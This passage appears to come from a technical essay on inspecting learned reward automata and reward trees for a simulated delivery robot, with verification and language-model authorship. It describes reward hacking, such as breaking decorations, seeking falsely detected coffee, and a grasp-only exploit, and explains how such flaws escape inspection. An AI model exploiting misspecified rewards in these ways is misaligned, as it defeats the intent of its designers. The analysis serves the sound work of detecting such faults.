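The missing arrow is visible partly because the other 1,023 combinations of items have one. But a reader who didn't know the rule couldn't tell whether its absence was a mistake or a deliberate exception. If all 1,024 arrows were missing, the drawing would be regular and would look less suspicious than it does with one missing.

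With the faulty coffee detector, the robot can take an empty cup from a shelf, fetch the mail, go to the office and still earn a reward of 1. As with the detector that missed potted plants, the automaton itself contains no error.

The penalty needs some arithmetic. Suppose the robot can carry on after breaking a decoration but loses 0.2, and training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.98 per step. A safe route takes 40 steps, so the delivery is worth $0.98^{40} \approx 0.446$ at the start. A shortcut takes 20 steps and breaks a decoration at the tenth, which makes it worth

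$$0.98^{20} - 0.2 \times 0.98^{10} \approx 0.504.$$

With a penalty of 0.2, the robot does better by breaking the decoration. In a building where the safe route takes only 30 steps, that route is worth 0.545, and the same penalty is large enough to make the robot take it. An inspector can read the penalty in the automaton but can't tell from the automaton alone whether it is large enough.

Reading the automaton can reveal some mistaken comparisons that watching the runs can't, but not all of them. Suppose people watched the runs through a camera that showed the robot's coffee but not its mail tray. They would call c o and c m o equally good, and the learner would return an automaton in which picking up the mail changes nothing. An inspector would notice this even if the same videos had fooled them too, because the automaton combines many separate judgements into one rule. But if the robot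 brought the mail to the office and then dropped it behind the door, the trace would still be c m o, and the automaton would look the same as if nobody had been fooled.

### Why some errors leave the automaton unchanged

The reward for a run $\tau$ with steps $x_1, \dots, x_T$ comes from two functions, one applied after the other:

$$R(\tau) = A\big(L(x_1), L(x_2), \dots, L(x_T)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the labelling function and $A$ is the automaton. An inspector who reads the automaton checks only $A$.

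Errors in the structure of the task, such as the wrong order or the missing arrow, are in $A$. The faulty coffee detector is an error in $L$. The fire door is harder to fix, because a run that wedges it open and a run that doesn't can have the same trace. The only remedy is to add a new proposition.

People's comparisons may still reveal an error that lies outside the automaton. Someone who watches both runs will probably prefer the one that left the fire door alone, but the learner can't fit that preference because the two traces are identical. A learner that tolerates mistakes will discard the comparison as noise, so inspectors should read the discarded comparisons as well as the automaton. REMAP would never collect this comparison, because its queries compare different traces and these two runs produce the same one.

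### Detector errors that the learner can and can't notice

A wrong detector can also produce contradictions during learning. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, give an example on a small office grid, where an agent must bring coffee to the office without touching an obstacle. A sensor wrongly reports an obstacle on one free square. Two routes then produce the same observations (coffee, obstacle, office), but one crosses a real obstacle, so only the other earns a reward. No reward machine can fit both runs, so a learner that requires a perfect fit would keep enlarging its machine, as JIRP did with noisy prices.

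In their other example, the agent may bring either coffee or water, and the sensor mistakes the water for coffee. This time there is no contradiction, because an ordinary machine for "coffee, then office" correctly predicts the reward of every run. An inspector would wrongly conclude that water doesn't count. If engineers later repaired the sensor and kept the machine, the agent would no longer earn anything for bringing water.

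The mistaken obstacle is therefore easier to discover than the mistaken water, although neither appears as an error in a finished machine. The faulty coffee detector is like the mistaken obstacle if the data contain runs with an empty cup and people noticed that it was empty. If the data contain no such runs, it is like the mistaken water.

Verginis and colleagues' algorithm tries to correct the labels as it learns. It estimates the probability that each proposition is true in each square and updates these estimates after each sensor reading. When the estimates have changed enough, it discards its reward machine and learns a new one.

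They tested this on 75 floor plans of real houses, where the task was to visit a bedroom or an office and then the kitchen. The algorithm inferred a reward machine on all 75. When they set the probabilities at random and never updated them, inference took unreasonably long on 12 floor plans, which they left out. On a harder task, the version without updates never produced a reward machine. Even with updates, inference became too slow for machines with more than seven states.

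The algorithm needs the error rates of its sensors. In an office task, a sensor that was always wrong worked as well as one that was always right, with a median of 776,000 training steps for each. The algorithm had the first sensor's error rate, so it could reverse every reading.

Suppose the coffee detector fires on empty cups, but the learner doesn't know this. It believes that the detector reports 90 per cent of real coffees and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. If the learner starts with even odds that the shelf holds coffee, three positive readings from empty cups would raise its probability to 99.9 per cent, and more would make it surer still. In the experiments by Verginis and colleagues, the sensor readings always followed the error rates that the learner assumed, and they leave sensors that break this assumption to future work. Their proof that the algorithm eventually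 learns the best behaviour also assumes that the labels become exactly right.

### Learning from uncertain detections

Even a sensor with known error rates can be unreliable at detecting something rare. In an example from Parac and colleagues, coffee is on two of the 108 squares of an office, and the sensor is right 99 per cent of the time on any square. Over one visit to every square, it should report coffee correctly about 1.98 times and falsely about 1.06 times, so each report has only a 65 per cent chance of being right.

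Parac and colleagues' learner, Prob-IRM, keeps such probabilities instead of treating each detection as a fact. It draws ten possible traces from every uncertain one and gives more weight to those drawn more often. It then searches for a reward machine that balances simplicity against the total weight of the traces the machine misclassifies. While acting, the agent doesn't know which state the machine is in, so it keeps a probability for each possible state.

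This changes what the numbers in the machine mean. Parac and colleagues assume a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. If $p_A$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities of being in the accepting and rejecting states before a step, and $p_A'$ and $p_R'$ are the probabilities after it, the agent receives

$$(p_A' - p_A) - (p_R' - p_R).$$

An agent that reaches the office with a 65 per cent chance of having coffee earns about 0.65, although the arrow in the drawing is labelled 1. Standing still can raise this reward. In a worked example, the agent stays on the same square for two more steps and the sensor fires each time. The estimated probability that it has coffee rises from 65 to 96 per cent, because the calculation treats each reading as new evidence. Parac and colleagues found that this had little effect in their experiments, but an inspector couldn't discover it from the drawing.

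The main office experiments with Prob-IRM used five sets of ten random maps and made the sensors for the first required items noisy. On the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task, Prob-IRM agents did about as well as agents with a correct handwritten machine, even when detections were only 80 per cent reliable. On a task with four locations in a fixed order, they did well at 90 per cent reliability but worse at 80 per cent, because of one difficult set of maps.

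With all sensors at 80 per cent, performance began to fall when tasks reached four locations and dropped sharply at five. Parać and colleagues explain that error-free examples of success become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. If the ten-item robot's detectors each had an independent 80 per cent chance of reporting a required event, all eleven events would register in only about 9 per cent of successful runs. In Parać and colleagues' earlier version of the method, the practical limit was about 75 per cent, and learning didn't finish within 24 hours on the coffee task when every sensor was noisy and detections were right only half the time.

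These results are encouraging for training agents, but several details make inspection harder.

The machine that works best may not be the one that matches the instructions. When every sensor on the coffee task was noisy, agents did better with the learned machine than with the correct one. With the correct machine, small chances of false coffee and office detections built up until the run could end too early. The learned machine's different structure slowed this buildup, but an inspector who compared it with the instructions would have rejected it. An arrow that looks wrong may be a mistake or an adjustment to an unreliable detector, and a reader can't tell which from the drawing alone.

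Learners that allow for noise may also discard rare but important events. Parac and colleagues warn that infrequent examples can look like noise and so receive little weight. A single accident with a decoration might be such an example. They also found that when they gave simplicity too much weight on the coffee-and-mail task, the learner returned machines too compact to solve it reliably.

A setting outside the automaton can matter as much as its transitions. A simpler method treats a detection as real if its probability exceeds a threshold. Parać and colleagues tried this on the coffee task with detections that were right 80 per cent of the time. A threshold of 70 per cent worked well, but one of 90 per cent rejected every detection and made learning impossible.

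The detector that matters most for safety may be the weakest. Parac and colleagues replaced their artificial sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random runs. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of its reports that are correct with the share of real events it reports. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Average F1 score over ten runs |
|---|---|
| Mail | 0.95 |
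| Coffee | 0.94 |
| Office | 0.72 |
| Decoration | 0.59 |

In the worst run, the decoration detector scored 0.40. Agents with these detectors performed below their best even with the correct handwritten machine. Someone inspecting that machine would see a correct ban on decorations and have no reason to suspect that it depended on the least reliable of the four detectors.

### When the learner also chooses what the symbols mean

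Some methods don't need hand-built detectors. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) starts with a known automaton and trains a neural network to map images to its symbols, without labeled images. The network adjusts this mapping until the automaton's predicted rewards match the rewards the agent receives. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses the same technique for agents that have to follow many different instructions.

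But rewards may not determine what the symbols mean. In Umili and colleagues' example, an agent has to visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order. Swapping the meanings of "pickaxe" and "door" changes none of the rewards, so the network can't learn which is which. They call such a swapped assignment an unremovable reasoning shortcut, because it would remain even if the agent had observed everything possible.

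The delivery robot has the same problem. In its automaton, c and m play identical roles, so a network could learn to output c when the robot picks up the mail. With ten items, there are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways to match the item symbols to the items, and all of them give the right rewards. The mix-up is harmless until someone edits the automaton. If an engineer removes the mail from the task, the robot will keep fetching the mail and leave the coffee behind, although the drawing shows the opposite.

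Umili and colleagues' algorithm finds all such shortcuts for a given automaton, about a thousand times faster than simpler methods. An inspector could use it to learn which names to distrust. For the two-item robot, it should flag coffee and mail.

In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) go further and train a network to learn the symbols and the automaton together. They fix the number of symbols and states in advance, and the network learns from rewards alone which observations each symbol represents and which state each transition leads to. They tested the method on grid-world tasks that require the agent to visit some objects and, in half of the tasks, avoid others. It generally outperformed recurrent neural networks, which store history in a form that is hard to read.

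Dewidar and Umili call their method "far more explainable" than ordinary deep reinforcement learning because automata are finite and compact. That is true of the transition table, but the symbols, like the states, are identified only by arbitrary numbers. To find out what symbol 3 means, an inspector could look at many images that activate it and guess what they have in common. In the image version of the task, each observation consists of 12,288 numbers, and the network that assigns it a symbol is as opaque as any other, so the symbols remain hard to interpret.

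You can't tell from an agent's performance which automaton is easier to read. Dewidar and Umili tried automata with 5 and 30 states, and the agents earned almost the same rewards. But with five symbols, the smaller automaton's transition table has 25 entries and the larger one's has 150. The experiments also gave the learner the correct number of symbols, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic. With too few symbols, the network might have to put coffee and tea under one symbol, and the inspector would see a single arrow where the task has two events.

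### What inspection found in reward trees

Decision trees learned from comparisons offer better evidence that reading a reward can reveal mistakes, because researchers have published examples. Bewley and colleagues examined a 17-leaf tree learned for a simulated aircraft that had to follow another. A program made the comparisons using a known reward, so the researchers could check the tree against that reward.

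They found several differences:

- The tree had learned the minimum altitude of 50 correctly.
- It had missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft. The smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3.
- It used some features that played no part in the true reward.
- One leaf gave a high reward for being far away, on the evidence of a single moment in one otherwise good run.

Agents using this tree scored slightly higher on the true reward than agents using the true reward itself, so testing the agents would not have revealed these faults.

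Bewley and colleagues also used the tree to trace a reward back to the data. They asked why one leaf, for flying too low, had a much lower reward than the leaf next to it. They found 49 comparisons between runs that reached the two leaves, and in all 49 the program had preferred the run that stayed higher. An inspector could use this kind of search to find comparisons where a video had fooled the person judging. Reward automata could allow a similar search, since software can remove comparisons and check which ones are needed to determine a particular arrow.

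*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) reports an omission that closely resembles the missing arrow for decorations. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, keeping the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. Kalra and Brown learned a reward tree with four leaves from comparisons of random runs. In those runs the pole usually fell long before the cart went too far, so the data contained little evidence about the cart's position.

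The tree rewarded small pole angles but had no clear limit on position. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because an agent trained on the tree still does well when the cart starts near the centre. To test for it, they also started the cart at the edge of the permitted range.

Inspection revealed misalignment in both studies that ordinary performance tests would have missed. But the researchers knew the true reward before they looked. Without that knowledge, a distance of 43.3 would probably have seemed reasonable, and only someone who knew that the cart had to stay near the centre would have noticed that the limit on position was missing. Programs supplied the comparisons in both cases, and neither study tested whether an independent reader could find the faults.

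Random mistakes in the comparisons may matter less than systematic ones. In Bewley and colleagues' experiments, the program could answer wrongly about 20 per cent of the time before performance dropped noticeably, and its errors were more common when two runs were close in quality. People who all watch through the same badly placed camera, however, make the same mistake repeatedly, and more comparisons would only reinforce it.

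Trees and automata also differ in which details a reader can see. Bewley and colleagues' tree contains the altitude limit, so a reader can see whether it is 50 or 40. In an ordinary reward machine, the limit would be inside the detector for a proposition such as "too low", and the reader would see only the proposition's name. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines also show such limits and, unlike these trees, can track history.

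Another problem with Kalra and Brown's trees, which Prob-IRM shares, is that an inspector can approve a simplified version of the reward without checking the one an agent would receive. During learning, each input goes down every branch with some probability, and the reward is an average over all the leaves. Using only the most likely leaf makes the tree easier to read, but Kalra and Brown found that the averaged version tends to guide training better.

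### Whether visible structure narrows the search

Advocates of reward automata can reply that no form of inspection catches every error, but that an automaton, unlike a neural network that scores whole runs, at least narrows down where the remaining errors can be. Once someone has checked the arrows, they need to examine only the detectors, the list of propositions and the reward values.

Having separate detectors could greatly reduce the testing that the delivery robot needs. To be 95 per cent sure that a detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of events, a tester needs 299 examples without a miss. Checking for false alarms to the same standard takes another 299, so each detector needs 598 tests. The ten-item robot has twelve detectors and needs 7,176 tests, which would take about 20 hours at ten seconds each. A reward without separate detectors might recognize decorations correctly with some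 combinations of items and not with others. Repeating the tests for all 1,024 combinations would bring the total to more than seven million.

The list of propositions is also quick to read, since it contains only c, m, o and d. An inspector can then ask colleagues what else the robot might do wrong, and someone may think of the fire door.

The saving depends on the detectors working equally well whatever the robot has done before. A large parcel could block the camera that looks for decorations, and the tester would then have to repeat the tests with different loads. The saving also depends on keeping structure and detectors separate during learning. The structure of Parac and colleagues' learned machine had changed to suit unreliable sensors, and Dewidar and Umili's method learns both parts at once, so an inspector would learn much less from checking either part alone.

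A more serious difficulty is that a trained agent doesn't encounter a random sample of situations. On the 108-square office grid, a detector can be right on more than 99 per cent of squares and still report coffee on one square that has none. If that square is closer to the office than the coffee machine is, an agent can get more reward by going there on every run. A tester could check all 108 squares, but a robot with a camera in a real building can see far too many images to check. The tests have to cover the situations that the agent will seek out, and nobody can be sure which those are until the agent has trained on the reward.

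## Having software check what people cannot read

The ten-item delivery robot's automaton has 1,026 machine states, too many for a person to read carefully. But it is still a finite table, and all of the infinitely many traces move between those states, so software can answer some questions about every trace exactly. This is the best reply to the objection that nobody can inspect a large automaton.

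### Searching for a reward after a broken decoration

Suppose a learner has returned the ten-item automaton with one mistake: when the robot is holding a particular set of four items, stepping on a decoration changes nothing. An inspector wants to know whether any run can break a decoration before the delivery and still earn the reward. Software can settle this with a reachability search, which works out everything that can happen from the starting state:

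1. Start with the pair "`none`, nothing broken".
2. From each new pair, follow all twelve events. If the event is d, change the second half of the pair to "decoration broken" for the rest of the trace.
3. If the output becomes 1 while nothing is broken, go no further from that pair, because accidents after the delivery don't matter.
4. If the output becomes 1 after a decoration has broken, stop and report the trace.
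5. If there are no new pairs left, no trace of any length violates the rule.

If the search tries short traces before long ones, the first violation it finds is as short as possible. Here, that violation has 12 events: the four items, d, the other six items and o.

The search has at most 2,052 pairs to visit and 24,624 arrows to follow. A computer that follows a million arrows per second would finish in about 0.02 seconds, whereas a person would need 17 hours to check the table. The inspector doesn't have to work out what each machine state means, because the question is written only in terms of events and outputs.

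The search time grows in proportion to the number of states and arrows, which roughly doubles with every added item. At the same speed, the search would take 46 seconds for 20 items and about three years for 40. Dividing the automaton can avoid this growth. In the parallel version described earlier, a three-state supervisor handles all decorations, so for this question software needs to search only those three states.

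### Comparing the automaton with a reference

An inspector who has a second automaton for the same task can use software to find a trace on which the two disagree. The software runs both in step, as described earlier for separating two candidates. Two ten-item automata have 1,052,676 pairs of states, but if they are equivalent and neither has redundant states, the search visits only 1,026 pairs, because each state is paired only with its counterpart.

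The shortest disagreement can't be very long. By a textbook result that *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* uses in its proofs, two automata with $n_1$ and $n_2$ states that differ at all must differ on some trace of at most

$$n_1 + n_2 - 1$$

events. To see why, put the states of both automata into groups that no trace of a given length can tell apart. Allowing one more event must split at least one group, or else no longer trace will ever split any. With only $n_1+n_2$ states to separate, the splitting soon ends. For two ten-item automata the limit is 2,051 events, though the missing arrow for d shows up after 12.

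The reference could be the 23-state parallel version, which a person can check in 23 minutes. Someone who fully trusts that version can use it directly as the reward, so comparing two automata is more useful when neither is certain to be right, for example when an engineer wrote one from the instructions and a learner built the other from people's comparisons. Suppose the engineer's automaton always forbids breaking decorations, while the learned one forbids it only when the robot is carrying hot coffee. Software can produce a short trace for people to judge, though it can't determine which automaton is right.

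### Leaving out traces that the environment can't produce

Some disagreements don't matter because they involve an order of events that can't occur, such as fetching the mail first in the building where the mail room lies behind the coffee machine. An unrestricted comparison could still report them, and the inspector would have to rule them out one at a time.

Software can avoid this by tracking the robot's position as well. It starts with the robot's first square and the starting states of both automata, then follows only moves that the floor plan allows. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a simulated car has to stop at intersections when it is on an ordinary road but not on a priority road. The learned reward machine differs from the true one, but both give the same rewards on every sequence of events the car can produce.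 Someone who compared the drawings might reject a machine that works correctly on those roads.

The same paper gives a limit on how long a trace this check might need. If two reward machines $A_1$ and $A_2$ disagree on anything that an environment $M$ can produce, they disagree on such a trace with at most

$$2^{|M|}\,(|A_1|+|A_2|+2)-1$$

events, where $|M|$ is the number of environment states and the other two sizes count machine states. The exponential comes from describing the environment by its events alone. Several squares may be possible after the same events, so the description has to track sets of squares, and there can be $2^{|M|}$ of these. Each machine also gains one extra state for wrong rewards. Combining the environment with each machine and applying the limit for ordinary automata gives the formula.

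For two ten-item automata on a 108-square office grid, the limit is about $7 \times 10^{35}$ events, which is useless in practice. But the search can follow one square at a time instead of a set of squares. By the argument about cutting out loops, described earlier, that limits a shortest disagreement to

$$108 \times 1{,}026^2 \approx 114 \text{ million steps.}$$

The exponential formula gives the smaller limit only for environments with up to 12 states.

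The table compares the work that the three checks require for ten items, again at a million steps per second. The figures are for a robot that can move in four directions and items that stay available after the robot takes them.

| Question | Combinations, at most | Time, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Can the robot break a decoration and still earn the reward? | 2,052 | 0.02 seconds |
| Does the automaton ever disagree with a reference? | 1,052,676 | 13 seconds |
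| Does it disagree on a run that the 108-square office allows? | 114 million | 8 minutes |

The last check needs a complete model of the environment, which is easy to get for a grid but not for a real building. If the model omits a second door to the mail room, the software will label a real disagreement as impossible.

### What is left for the inspector

With these tools, the inspector writes properties and judges short traces instead of reading the diagram. This suits people better in one respect, because people in the earlier experiments judged single traces more accurately than whole specifications. One property can also replace many comparisons, as the template for the ban on decorations did earlier.

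People can get the property wrong. If it is too strict, like the earlier rule against ever stepping on a decoration, the software will return a run with an accident after the delivery, and a person can see that the property is at fault. A property that is too weak is harder to notice, because the check can pass and leave no trace to look at. For example, the faulty automaton satisfies "stepping on a decoration never immediately earns a reward".

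The inspector also has to think of the property to check. Someone who asks only about decorations won't learn that an automaton rewards deliveries without the mail. A general request, such as one for the shortest trace that earns a reward, can reveal this. If the automaton doesn't require the mail, that trace omits it and has ten events instead of eleven. The same request wouldn't reveal the missing arrow for d, since the agent never touches a decoration in the shortest successful run.

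For the delivery robot, the inspector could write enough properties to cover everything. But those properties would determine the value of every trace, so an engineer could turn them directly into a reward automaton and nobody would need to learn one. Learning from comparisons is most useful when people can't state everything they want, and in that case the properties leave part of the automaton unchecked.

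### Language models as authors

Language models can write reward automata from a description of the task. In *ARM-FM*, one model writes the machine, the code for its detectors and a plain-language description of each state. A second model criticizes the result, and the first revises it. The paper calls the machines "both interpretable and easily modifiable". Its experiments measured how well agents learned from the machines, and for 1,000 tasks another language model judged whether the machines and code were correct. Larger models wrote correct machines more reliably. Neither the learning results nor the language model's judgments show whether a person can find a mistake in a machine.

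There is some evidence that the machines are easy to modify. People had to step in for three of the seven environments or groups of environments:

- In one, the machine didn't account for the agent dropping a key after picking it up. A person pointed this out, and the model added the transition.
- In another, rewards were too rare for the agent to learn from. A person suggested rewarding it for entering new rooms.
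- In a set of robot-arm tasks, the agent learned to grasp an object without moving it to its destination. A person changed the sizes of the rewards.

A reachability search could have found the dropped-key mistake if someone had thought to check for dropped keys. The other two problems concerned how agents learn, so searching the automaton for forbidden traces wouldn't have revealed them.

*ARM-FM* also says that no loop in the machine should have a positive total reward, which software could check without knowing the task. Otherwise an agent might repeat the loop instead of finishing. In the corrected key task, picking up the key adds 0.1 and losing it subtracts 0.1, so the loop passes. But with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an agent that alternately picked up and dropped the key forever would still earn a total of about 0.05. *ARM-FM* therefore also requires the final reward to exceed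 anything an agent can earn without finishing, and an inspector would have to check that condition too.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, compared machines written by a language model, Gemma-4-31B, with machines written by experts. The model wrote ten machines for each of 12 tasks. All 120 were equivalent to the experts' machines when the model was given the experts' propositions, and 114 were when it also had to choose the propositions. The other six were malformed, for instance because two arrows applied at once, and software can detect that kind of fault.

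These results are for small tasks, and Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested equivalence only on successful traces of up to 15 events. By the formula for ordinary automata, that length is certain to be enough for two machines with eight states each. One of their tasks, visiting both red objects, then both blue ones, then both green ones, needs at least ten states, so a guarantee would require traces of up to 19 events. A real difference would most likely have appeared in shorter traces, but running the machines in step would have removed the doubt.

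The model also struggled when subtasks could be done in any order, which is also what makes the delivery robot's automaton so large. In the experiment with expert propositions, it wrote one small machine for each independent subtask, and software combined them. When Parac, Ardon and colleagues asked for a single flat machine instead, the model failed all ten times on three of the four robot-arm tasks. One of these was to open a drawer and a window, each with its own lock. The drawer and the window each have three stages (locked, unlocked and open), so the flat machine needs only about nine states. Engineers would therefore do better to have a language model write the small machines and have software combine them.

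### Language models as readers

Both projects already use language models to read automata. *ARM-FM* used one as a critic and another as a judge. Parac, Ardon and colleagues used Gemma to translate its own propositions into the experts' terms before comparing the machines, so the figure of 114 depends partly on those translations. If a model misreads a proposition in the same way both times, two different machines can appear to match.

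An inspector can reduce this dependence by asking the model for a trace whenever it flags an automaton as wrong. Software can run the trace, and a person can judge it. The model can also suggest hundreds of properties for software to check, including some that the inspector hadn't considered. If a suggestion is bad, the inspector loses only the time spent looking at a trace. If the model finds nothing wrong, however, the inspector has no trace to check and learns little.

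### What people still have to trust

Someone has to trust the program that performs the search, but this is becoming less of a problem. Software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified, used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. People who use such proofs needn't trust Claude, because a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, as Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025). A search program for finite automata is short, so proving it correct should now be practical.

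Claude could also prove that some detectors are correct. For example, if a detector is code that reads the robot's coordinates, Claude could prove that it reports d on exactly the squares listed as containing decorations. Proofs may also help with counting machines, since no general search is certain to finish for them. Some of those machines will have no proof either way.

Every proof depends on its specification and on a model of the surroundings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover particular ways of running each library, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled computer. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and model. For a reward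 automaton, that means choosing the properties to check, the list of propositions and, for the restricted check, the floor plan.

Detectors that use a camera are the hardest to check, because nobody has a formal definition of what a decoration looks like in an image. Checks on the automaton use the same propositions as the automaton, so they pass even if a detector is wrong. In the robot-arm environment that Parac, Ardon and colleagues used, Gemma was right about whether the window was fully open 59 per cent of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 64 per cent of the time. On the task of closing and locking the drawer and window, agents using the same expert-written machine succeeded in 53 per cent of runs with Gemma's labels and 97 per cent with correct ones. Another training method reached 92 per cent with Gemma's labels, so the damage also depends on how the agent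 learns, which no check of the automaton covers.
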